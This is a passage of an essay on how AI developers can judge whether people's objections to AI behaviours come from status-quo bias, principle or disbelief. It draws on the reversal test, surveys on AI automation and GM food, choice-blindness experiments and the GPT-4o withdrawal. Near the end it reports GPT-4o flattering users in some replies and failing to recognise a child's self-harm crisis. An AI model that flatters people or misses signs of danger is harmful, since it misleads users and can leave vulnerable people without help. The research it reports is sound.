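Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, suggest another use for the test, having people think it through to see whether they change their minds. They would take a change of view as a reason to think biases affect people's attitudes. It would be only weak evidence, since respondents can usually tell which answer a researcher hopes to hear. Caviola and colleagues also point out that a bias doesn't by itself make an objection unsound. A person may dislike more disagreement out of habit and still be right that it would waste her time.

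Some people who reject both an increase and a decrease have an obvious reason. If an assistant raises its most serious concerns first, raising fewer could mean missing real mistakes, and raising more could mean quibbling. Other quantities are best when balanced. Bostrom and Ord note that for someone whose welfare is average, raising or lowering her intelligence would make society less equal. Similarly, people who want an assistant to criticise two political parties equally often will reject a shift in either direction, and nobody should suspect them of bias.

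### Objections the test can't reach

Many objections to AI concern what a system does, not how much it does. Someone who thinks a machine should never sentence a defendant isn't claiming that machines now sentence the ideal number of defendants. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for quantities that vary continuously and for judgements about consequences. They leave open the possibility that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and say their tests can't fully address objections based on that view.

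A developer could try to express the objection as a quantity by asking what share of defendants a machine should sentence. If the share is now zero, the developer can't propose the opposite change, because the share can't go lower. The developer could still randomly assign people to read about one of two imaginary countries, one where machines sentence nobody and one where they sentence 30% of defendants. If both groups want the share to be zero, status-quo bias alone doesn't explain their answers. The answers still don't show whether people object on principle or think that machines would sentence badly.

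Other proposals have no meaningful opposite. For example, an assistant either tells people that it is an AI or it doesn't, and replacing written answers with spoken ones has no reverse. The test also has nothing to detect where everyone agrees which direction is better, as with the rate of factual errors. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they miss one way of meeting the burden of proof.

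### Whether favouring what exists is a mistake

Bostrom and Ord define status-quo bias as an inappropriate preference, so for them it is always a mistake. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines it as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo. This definition leaves open whether the preference is rational, and Nebel argues that it can be fully rational. A good sign of this tendency is that the person would lose the preference on learning that the option wasn't current. Randomly labelling options as current tests for the same tendency across groups of people.

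He begins with theories on which people's reasons come only from their own preferences. Defenders of these theories usually criticise a preference by showing that the person would lose it if she were better informed, or that it is arbitrary. But people often favour the status quo even when they know just as much about the alternatives. And caring about what exists now is not obviously more arbitrary than caring about what happens to oneself.

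Nebel tests the charge of arbitrariness by imagining a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right side of the road without causing accidents or making anyone relearn anything. Many people would say that the fact that Britain drives on the left now is no reason to continue. Nebel thinks this seems right because nothing about the left side makes it worth keeping. But a theory on which all reasons come from preferences can't use that explanation, because it appeals to a feature of the thing itself.

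His other argument concerns theories that do allow such reasons. It relies on G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen's two main grounds are that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and that they can value it because of its relation to them. He also thinks that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything.

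*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, he should have kept *David*. Someone who would exchange it for any slightly better statue cares about the amount of beauty in the world but not about the statue. He allows that a large enough improvement could justify the exchange, but people would still have reason to regret the loss.

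If Cohen is right, a person can reject both an increase and a decrease without claiming that the present level is ideal. She can say that either change would damage something valuable that already exists, such as a way of life. Nebel argues that many preferences for the status quo pass the reversal test for this reason, although the reason may be too weak to settle whether to make the change.

Ralf Bader's review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes Cohen's essay, raises a difficulty with giving things extra value because they exist. Suppose an old statue is worth 10, its replacement would be worth 12, and anything that exists gets 3 extra points. Before the exchange, people would give up 13 to gain 12, so they should keep the old statue. But once the new one exists, it is worth 15, and they should be glad somebody made the exchange. Bader suggests treating existing things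 as having a status that people should respect, instead of giving them extra value.

Another objection is that Cohen's examples may not involve any sacrifice of value. Sass points out in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that an old building's history can be part of its value. If so, a more convenient new building may be worth less, and someone who wants the best outcome should keep the old one. Sass still thinks people may have more reason to preserve a historic thing than its value alone would give them, perhaps out of respect for their heritage.

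Pugh and colleagues also suspect that a thing's history matters more than its existence. Suppose Michelangelo has just finished *Eve*, without harming *David*, and immediately thinks of a better statue he could make from the same material. Destroying *Eve* seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, although both exist.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds further problems with protecting everything valuable that exists. Nobody has to preserve a sandcastle forever, or refuse to exchange a pleasant sensation for a more pleasant one. People may also want to restore something that a recent change destroyed, but Cohen's principle would protect whatever replaced it. Nebel instead proposes that people have reason to preserve valuable things that can fare well or badly. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to preserve things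 on people's attachments, which are painful to break. Quigley also argues that people who always look for something better may be less happy than people who are content with what they have.

Attachment can also make people accept too little. Nebel discusses an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Erin fails as a dancer, becomes a painter and trains herself to prefer painting. Dorsey argues that this preference doesn't make painting better for her, because what is better for a person shouldn't depend on what she is likely to get. Nebel replies that this principle would also rule out counting the time, effort or money needed to switch, which is an uncontroversial reason for keeping things as they are. Nebel agrees that a woman who comes to prefer being dominated is mistaken, but he attributes her mistake to what is bad about domination.

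### What a failed test allows a developer to infer

Suppose people reject both more and less disagreement, can't say why, and change their favourite level when the label changes. A developer might want to ignore their preference for the current level and train the assistant towards m, the level these people would favour on its merits. If Nebel or Cohen is right, the results show that these people care whether a level is the current one, but showing that this is a mistake takes a further argument.

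That argument is fairly easy to make about the imaginary company. Its assistant has no history with the respondents, and they know that the company picked the level at random. A rate of 12 disagreements per 100 conversations also seems unlikely to be worth preserving for its own sake. Even on Cohen's view, the preference for the status quo in this survey is probably mostly bias.

The developer shouldn't subtract the same pull towards the status quo from the answers of people who use a real assistant. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for two years may value its particular manner because of that history. A school whose teachers have always written pupils' reports by hand may value the practice itself as well as the information in the reports. These people might give the same answers as the strangers in the survey, but for reasons that Cohen and Quigley would accept.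 Caviola and colleagues are more suspicious of such preferences because they think most people would care less about the status quo if they reflected on it. But they agree that someone who still values it after reflection isn't making a mistake. A developer can therefore tell users what their earlier answers implied and ask whether they still hold the same view.

Cohen's reasons apply only to things that are valuable, and an improvement can outweigh them. Nebel warns that people can use the conservative principle to rationalise a preference, especially when the status quo is unjust or harmful. Suppose a bank's loan system turns down good applicants from one district, and its staff reject every proposed change because they are used to the system. Even if the staff are attached to the system, that gives the rejected applicants no reason to put up with it.

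## Varying the benefits and asking for reasons

The reversal test reveals little about why someone thinks a machine should never sentence a defendant. A developer can learn more by keeping the use the same and varying how well the system performs. If the person objects because she expects an AI judge to make mistakes, she should accept one that makes fewer mistakes than human judges do. If she objects because she believes only a person may take away another person's freedom, a lower error rate shouldn't change her answer.

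### Raising the stated performance

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Friis and Riley (2025) applied this test to the American labour market. Each of their 2,357 participants rated about ten jobs from a list of 940, first for AI with its present abilities and then for an imagined AI that does the job better than people and costs less. Participants supported automating 30% of the jobs with present AI and 58% with the better AI. The improvement made no difference to support for automating the jobs of clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

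Friis and Riley also measured how strongly people found the use of AI in each job morally repugnant, meaning wrong in itself whatever the benefits. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the survey, lists the highest and lowest scores on their scale of 1 to 7.

| Most repugnant | Score | Least repugnant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
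| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

An AI transport planner would be about as new to most people as an AI priest, yet their scores differ by 3.5 points. A general dislike of new things can't explain that difference, although people may be more attached to existing arrangements in religion than in traffic planning.

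Friis and Riley class 12% of occupations as off limits for moral reasons. If none of these are among the 58%, about 30% of occupations are in neither group. People didn't support giving these jobs even to the better AI, but they didn't consider it morally off limits either. Refusing even a better AI is therefore not always a principled objection.

The totals are more reliable than the results for single jobs. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. If 25 people split evenly on a job, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The 30% and 58% figures are shares of occupations, so a job that barely crossed the threshold counts as much as one where nearly everybody changed their mind.

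Participants could probably guess the purpose of the second question, and some may have raised their ratings to suit it. As with the reversal test, a developer can avoid this by putting each question to a different group. The developer then can't tell which individuals would have changed their answers.

For some jobs, it is unclear what "better" means. A motorcycle is faster than any sprinter, but nobody wants motorcycles in the 100 metres, because the purpose of the race is to see what people can do. Similarly, some believers may care who says a prayer, and some parents may care who comforts a child. As with the condolence letter, the person doing the job is part of what they value, so the developer can't improve performance while keeping everything else the same.

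A "better and cheaper" AI may also fail to address many practical worries. Someone who refuses AI cashiers because human cashiers need the wages is worried about a consequence, and a cheaper machine makes it more likely that they will lose those wages. Her objection would stay the same or grow stronger, and a developer who looked only at her two ratings would wrongly conclude that she objects on principle. The developer can avoid this mistake by also changing other features of the proposal, one at a time and with different groups.

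| Added to the description of a better AI | Whose refusal it should change |
|---|---|
| A person reviews each decision and can overturn it | People who want somebody to answer for mistakes |
| Nobody loses a job or pay | People worried about workers |
| A public body runs the system | People who distrust the company |
| Another country has used it for twenty years | People put off by its being new or untried |

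Anyone who still refuses after all of these changes may have a principled objection, or may not believe the description.

### Opposition that doesn't depend on benefits

Some researchers ask opponents directly whether any benefit would change their minds, instead of describing a better system. People show consequence insensitivity when they say their opposition to something would stay the same even if it proved safe and beneficial. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues that went through several versions in 2025 and 2026, looked for this by surveying representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the use.

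Most of these opponents gave answers that did not depend on the practice's consequences. Most also said that doing a little of it would be as wrong as doing a lot, and that it would be wrong even in a society that accepted it. The researchers take these answers as signs of a moral motive.

In statistical models, a single underlying factor best described people's moral reactions to the different uses. A person who objected more strongly than average to one use tended to object more strongly to the others. This is compatible with the large differences between jobs that Friis and Riley found. Suppose three people rate the repugnance of an AI clerk at 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and of an AI priest at 5, 6 and 7. All three find the priest much worse, but their order from least to most strict stays the same.

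Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues interpret the single factor as a general moral sentiment rather than a separate weighing of risks and benefits for each use. But a general belief that AI makes mistakes, or distrust of the companies that sell it, could also make the same people strict about every use.

The researchers invited participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, to do a task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. Since the survey answers predicted behaviour more than a year later, even when avoiding AI meant giving up a benefit, they were not just clicks from people with no view. But a settled habit of avoiding AI, or a lasting belief that it is unreliable, could also reduce use, so the result doesn't show that a principle was responsible.

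A principle about one use may not extend to related uses. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Participants judged six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated their agreement with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

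Agreement with those statements was almost unrelated to people's average support for the six uses, but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, the least popular use in every country. Even for that system, believing that AI benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor. So people seem to have a general attitude to AI that affects their view of most military uses, and some also have a narrower objection to machines that kill on their own. A developer would be wrong to count that narrower objection as opposition to all military AI.

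The three statements are weaker evidence of principle than they look, because the survey never varied the benefits. Someone could call autonomous weapons morally unacceptable because she expects them to kill the wrong people. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that measuring such conditional opposition would require questions that vary factors such as performance and civilian harm.

### Principle or unreasoning reaction

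Researchers and critics disagree about how to interpret answers that stay the same whatever the consequences. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that opposition that persists despite proof of benefit stems from moral intuitions, which then guide later reasoning. But someone acting on a principle would also give the same answer. A person who thinks it wrong to buy votes won't change her mind on hearing that the buyer would govern well, and few people would say she hadn't thought about it.

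Both explanations predict the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which is correct. Anyone who calls the answer unreasoning needs other evidence, such as signs that the person contradicts the principle elsewhere or ignores arguments relevant to it.

Research on genetically modified (GM) food has examined this question in more depth than research on AI. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked a representative sample of Americans about genetically engineering plants and animals. Of the 803 people with usable answers, 515 (64%) were opposed. Of those, 366 (71%) agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers called them absolutists and suggested that arguments about risks and benefits wouldn't influence them.

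They tested that suggestion in a pilot study with 355 online workers. Some read and rated ten arguments for GM food before answering the question about prohibition, and others did so afterwards. Absolute opposition was 29% among those who read the arguments first and 35% among the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance. But if the groups were about equal in size, the results are also compatible with a fall of 15 points, so the pilot doesn't establish that arguments fail to reduce absolute opposition.

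Opponents may also respond to arguments that aren't about safety or benefits. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a talk by Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), concluded that opponents of genetically engineered food respond specifically to answers to their moral objections. If that is right, it counts against calling their opposition unreasoning. A person who objects that scientists are playing God has no reason to change her mind because of crop yields, but she may reconsider if someone points out that farmers have reshaped plants for thousands of years.

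*Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) surveyed 636 Germans and put matching questions to opponents and supporters of genetically engineered food. Opponents agreed with an average of 2.29 of three absolutist statements. Supporters agreed with an average of 1.42 of three equally absolute statements on their own side, one of which said that GM crops should be allowed no matter how great the risks and how small the benefits. Anyone who discounts opponents for being insensitive to evidence should therefore discount many supporters too.

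The German survey also included three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, which psychologists use to measure whether people stop to reflect. Opponents solved 0.86 of them on average and supporters 0.82, a difference well within chance. This comparison doesn't separate absolutists from other opponents, but it provides no evidence that opponents as a group think less carefully.

Participants also considered a runaway train that will kill five workers unless somebody diverts it towards one. Among opponents of GM food, 66.5% would divert it, compared with 78.9% of supporters. Opponents were therefore slightly more reluctant to judge acts by their results, as one would expect if some were applying a broader moral outlook. But since most opponents would divert the train, most are not absolutists about everything.

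Insensitivity to consequences is also too strict a test of whether an objection is principled. As Jauernig and colleagues explain, absolutists disregard consequences entirely, but most moral theories that go beyond consequences still give them some weight. Suppose a woman thinks that a person should decide asylum claims. She refuses an AI that would make 10% fewer mistakes than human officials, but reluctantly accepts one that would make 90% fewer, because wrongful refusals can cost lives. Her principled reason for wanting a human official outweighed the smaller improvement but not the larger one. A survey that offered only the larger improvement would record her objection as one about performance. Developers should therefore test several levels of performance, and ask people who accept the AI whether they still see something wrong with using it.

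### Whether people accept the premise

Someone who refuses a system described as safe may not believe the description. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, made this objection to the GM food survey. They compared it to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes and be unable to imagine any such benefits. They would seem insensitive to harm, although they would be answering that way because of the harm to children.

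Gray and Schein also reanalysed the survey data. Among the supposed absolutists, the belief that GM food is risky was by far the best predictor of wanting to restrict it, and a slightly better predictor than among other opponents. They concluded that people were wrong about the basis of their own judgements. Inbar, Scott and Rozin rejected this in their reply, *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*.

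The correlation can't settle the dispute. People who believe that GM food is dangerous may want to ban it for that reason, but people who already think it wrong may come to believe that it is dangerous. Scott and colleagues had pointed out that beliefs about risk may follow from attitudes. To find out, researchers can change what people believe about the risk, or at least ask them to imagine a different risk, and see whether their opposition changes.

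Royzman and colleagues did something like this in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* Across five studies, they found that most supposed absolutists misunderstood the question about prohibition, couldn't validly answer it, or both. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out those who couldn't validly answer it, absolutism fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

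This is strong evidence that the original question overstates absolutism, but the "nearly zero" result depends partly on how respondents were screened. Someone may resist imagining safe GM food because her objection is not about safety. If the researchers exclude her for not imagining the scenario, they remove the kind of person they are trying to count. The same risk arises when researchers exclude protest answers from surveys about AI.

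Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) later surveyed 1,599 people in three countries for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* and found that 81% of American opponents, 87% of German ones and 93% of French ones were consequence-insensitive. These people considered the issue more important than other opponents did, were less willing to eat the food and were more willing to campaign against it, so their opposition was sincere. But someone convinced that the food is poisonous would also avoid it and campaign against it, so these findings don't answer the objection about the premise.

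Unfamiliarity may also contribute to absolutist answers. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) found that a tendency to feel creeped out by strange and slightly abnormal events predicted absolutist opposition to GM food, but a tendency to feel disgusted by them did not. This is only a correlation, but a developer shouldn't assume that novelty had no influence on someone who says "no matter what".

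For an AI system, the simplest safeguard is to ask people what they imagined. Suppose a developer tells 100 people that an AI makes half as many mistakes as a human official, and 42 still refuse it. The developer then asks everyone how many mistakes they would expect. Of the 42 who refused, 25 expect at least as many as a human would make. The other 17 believe the description and refuse anyway. Between 17% and 42% would therefore refuse regardless of the error rate, because nobody knows how the 25 would answer if they believed the description.

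The developer shouldn't drop those 25 people or treat their disbelief as a mistake. They may have heard similar promises about earlier systems that failed. Showing them test results from an independent body would be better than repeating the claim, and would help show whether their answers depend on the error rate.

### What people say about their reasons

Another approach is to ask people why they refused, but people can give sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they talked about differences in the stockings instead.

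Wu tested whether people who judge AI responses would notice if somebody changed their choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses. After half of the comparisons, a new page presented a response as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, it was actually the one they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

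In one comparison, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this second answer as "specific and accurate".

It would be a mistake to conclude that 91% of explanations were invented. Wu sorted all 200 by the text they referred to.

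| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swapped response, which the person had rejected | 21.0% |
| The response the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response" | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended a choice the person hadn't made. More than a third described the original choice, so those participants apparently remembered what they had liked and didn't notice, or didn't mention, that the page showed something else. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have kept quiet during the task because they thought it was a fault in the website, or worried that complaining would affect their pay.

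The experiment has other limits. Fifty people is a small sample, and language models did the first sorting of the explanations. The page showed only one response, whereas professional rating tools often keep both in view. Many participants probably had weak preferences, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time and guessing would have matched 50%.

People are more likely to notice a swap when it concerns something they care about. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people detected 13% of swaps between photographs of faces, but 33% to 50% of swaps that reversed their answers on moral questions. An explanation of why machines shouldn't sentence defendants may therefore be more reliable than one of why one summary was better than another. Still, people missed at least half of the moral reversals at the time, so even on moral questions a confident explanation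 doesn't prove that the reason came before the answer.

Asking people to explain a view can also change it. Wu describes studies in which people later favoured faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and in which reversing people's recorded political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. A developer should therefore ask for the reason on the same page as the choice, with both responses visible. It may also help to have raters state their criteria before they see the responses, so that the criteria can't come from the choice.

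Explanations from AI judges aren't a safe substitute. Wu told 15 language models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the response they had in fact rejected. Nine nearly always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. For some models, the correction depended on that text. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer contained only a choice without reasoning, its rate of accepting the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

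*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that people who moralise AI usually defend their opposition in practical terms. They may be making up respectable reasons for a gut reaction. Or they may hold a principle but expect practical arguments to persuade more people, as a vegetarian who objects to killing animals might talk to a meat-eating friend about health. Some may have both kinds of reason and mention the practical ones because they are easier to explain.

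An opponent who loses one argument and moves on to another without changing her conclusion may be rationalising, but a person with several reasons would do the same. Suppose a rater rejects the shop assistant that stops to ask because its questions waste time, distract staff and interfere with the owner's decisions. If each reason has a weight of 2 and the benefit of catching mistakes has a weight of 3, she starts with 6 points against and 3 in favour. If the developer shows that the questions waste no time, she still has 4 against and 3 in favour, so she is right to say no. She should accept only after losing a second reason. After each reply, the developer should ask how strongly she still objects, because losing a real reason should weaken her objection even if she still says no.

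### What stated reasons are good for

A reason is still useful when nobody knows whether it caused the refusal, because a developer can use it to make testable predictions. In the shop example, a developer could show raters a log in which nine of ten questions caught a real mistake. The log should persuade a larger share of the raters who called the questions pointless than of those who said the decision belongs to the owner.

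Suppose 40 raters call the questions pointless and 20 say that the decision is the owner's. If the log changes the minds of 24 of the 40 but only 3 of the 20, people's stated reasons predict what will persuade them. If it persuades half of each group, the reasons are poor predictors, even if they are sincere. Counting reasons can't replace this test, because even if 60% of refusals in a survey mention mistakes, a more accurate system might not win over 60% of those who refused.

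Reasons can also reveal facts that the developer has missed. One rater might write that the shop's older customers pay by cheque and need the notice period to post a new amount. Another might write that the law requires the notice, regardless of the shop's terms. The developer can check both claims without knowing the raters' motives. A true claim matters even if the rater thought of it only after voting, and even if only one rater in a thousand mentioned it.

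The same holds for moral arguments. Suppose someone argues that a defendant has a right to face a judge who can understand what prison is like. It is no weaker because she felt uneasy about machines before she could put the argument into words. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, treats principled opposition to AI this way, accepting that it could be reasonable and then asking whether it is.

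Examining an objection on its merits can also weaken the case for it. Friis and Riley found that the occupations in which people resist AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionate numbers of white and female workers. They warn that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality, although it partly reduces inequality between men and women. Someone who opposes AI therapists may have a sound principle and still need to justify her willingness to let AI replace file clerks.

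## Giving people time, information and discussion

If people reject an AI behaviour only because it is unfamiliar, their objections should fade as they use it, learn how it works or discuss it with others. A developer can test this by giving people time, information or discussion and then asking them again. But objections can also fade for other reasons.

Suppose 60 of 100 users dislike the shop assistant that stops to ask about the notice period, and only 35 of them still dislike it after a month. Some of the other 25 may have got used to the interruptions. Some may have expected the questions to be useless and found that most helped catch real mistakes, so their performance objection no longer applies. Others may have decided that complaining was pointless. The 35 are easier to interpret, because novelty is unlikely to be their reason after a month of daily use. It is therefore easier to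 rule out mere unfamiliarity when an objection lasts than to confirm it when an objection fades.

### Telling early dislike from lasting harm

Software companies often have to judge whether an early reaction to a change will last. They usually run an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft test that replaced the Outlook.com button on the MSN homepage with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, which looked like a success, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people kept clicking because they expected the button to work as before, and stopped once they learned it had changed. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying its users.

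To measure how a reaction changes with experience, Sadeghi and colleagues compare each group with itself over time. Let T₁ and T₂ be the average scores of people on the new version early and late in the test, and C₁ and C₂ the same averages for people on the old version:

effect of experience = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Suppose satisfaction with the new shop assistant rises from 5.0 to 6.2 over a month, while satisfaction with the old one rises from 6.5 to 6.7. The effect of experience is 1.2 − 0.2, or 1.0, and the gap between the two versions shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5. Subtracting the old version's change removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a quiet month in the shops, but not something that affects only one version. For example, questions about the notice period are more useful in a month when many shops change their prices.

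Even a clear fading pattern may not mean that people have adjusted. In another Microsoft test, with about 300,000 users in each group, people on the new version saw a special page about an app's latest changes when they first opened the app after an update. Views of the app's regular page were down 5.07% in the first three days but only 1.23% by the third week, a difference that could have been chance. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the recovery to users learning. But the special page appeared only once, in place of the regular one, so some of the early drop was automatic and would have shrunk even if users had learned nothing.

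A more direct method is to compare users who are new to a change with users who have had it for a long time. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google did this. One group saw a changed arrangement of search ads for months, while another saw the old arrangement except on a single day, when it got the changed one. Both groups saw the same arrangement that day, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from what they had seen before. Google also ended tests by putting everyone on the same version and checking whether the groups still behaved differently.

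People's willingness to click on ads changed gradually, settling at a level that depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. On phones, the long-term effects were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years. A test lasting a few days would have missed these effects. A developer who waits for users to get used to an annoying assistant may likewise find that they learn to ignore it.

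Companies can also keep a holdout group, which stays on the old version while everyone else receives one change after another. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes Facebook's holdout group as a way to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period. This is useful for AI assistants because users may dislike the combined effect of several updates even if they don't object to any single one.

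All these comparisons can mislead if people who dislike the new version leave. Suppose 60 of 100 users dislike it, half of those 60 quit within a month, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 70 who remain, 30 dislike it, so dislike seems to have fallen from 60% to 43%. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) discusses this survivorship bias. The developer should contact the people who left. If they don't reply, the developer can say only that between 30% and 60% of the original users dislike the new version.

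Usage can also rise because a product has become worse. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that making a search engine worse causes people to search more at first, because they have to try again. Confusing answers from an AI assistant could lengthen conversations in the same way.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best-documented case of users rejecting a new AI model is the protest over GPT-4o. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only paying subscribers got it back. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

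For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Yiwen Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count under two reasons, so the shares below total more than 100%.

| Reason | Share of posts with a reason | Would using the new model remove it? |
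|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a relationship | 36.7% | Only if the person forms a new attachment or stops missing the old one |
| Style of conversation and quality of replies | 30.6% | Yes if it is habit, no if the old style really suited the person better |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% | No, because the complaint is about how OpenAI made the decision |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% | Only if the person finds that the new model can do the same job |
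| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25.2% | Probably not |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% | Partly, as the person builds up a new history |

Attachment was the largest category in these posts, but more than a quarter of them mentioned rights, and a similar share mentioned the lack of a substitute. Getting used to GPT-5 wouldn't resolve a complaint that OpenAI took away a product people had paid for. The shares are approximate because Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. They also describe only people who joined the protest. The 6,270 accounts posted about ten times each on average, so a few determined people could have strongly influenced the totals.

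*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One user who ran a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow". The switch itself harmed this user, so it was reasonable to object even if GPT-5 was better. Another user, who had named the assistant, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." No improvement in GPT-5 would meet that objection, because this user wanted one particular companion. On Cohen's view, such an attachment could be a reason to object rather than a bias.

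Lai also found signs that the way OpenAI made the change provoked some of the protest. About half of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" (16 of 31) also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Psychologists use the term reactance for the tendency to resist when somebody takes away a choice. If reactance contributed to the protest, people might have objected less to the same model had they been free to refuse it. But 31 posts is a small sample, and people who write that a company forced them to do something may be more inclined to write about rights anyway.

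Reactions also differed by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, classified 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found that 78% of the Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the English ones. English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. A developer who read only English posts could have underestimated how many users felt they had lost a companion.

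### Whether the users were missing something real

People who say that a new model is worse may be right, or they may be reacting to the change itself. The data company Surge AI had 490 paid evaluators compare GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o without telling them which was which. In 850 conversations on personal topics, such as venting or asking for sensitive advice, they preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%, with 9% ties. The margin of error on the five-point gap is more than six points either way, so the evaluators may have had no overall preference, although Surge AI calls the result a clear preference for GPT-4o.

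People who judged the replies without knowing the model's name did notice differences in style. They found flattery to be a problem in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's, and were more likely to say that GPT-5 sounded robotic. Users who found GPT-5 colder were therefore describing something that strangers could also detect.

A public website ran a similar blind test. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind-test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* (2025) reports that a slight majority of people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. These people chose to take the test and share their results. The site's creator told both models to write short answers without formatting, so that people couldn't easily recognise the models. This made the blind comparison fairer but removed some of the expansive style that GPT-4o's supporters said they liked.

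Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the more specific claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They put 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief and loneliness, to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had a language model score the replies. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional.

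This is evidence against a large loss of empathy, but not against the users' whole complaint. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 model that Surge AI tested. People may also miss jokes, warmth or particular phrasing that an empathy score does not measure. A scripted ten-message conversation also cannot measure what someone loses after a year of daily use.

The crisis scores are a reason not to treat a model's popularity as proof of its quality. In a scenario about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the danger in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. A user could be right that GPT-4o was more pleasant to talk to and still not know how it would respond in an emergency.

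### What happened after the return

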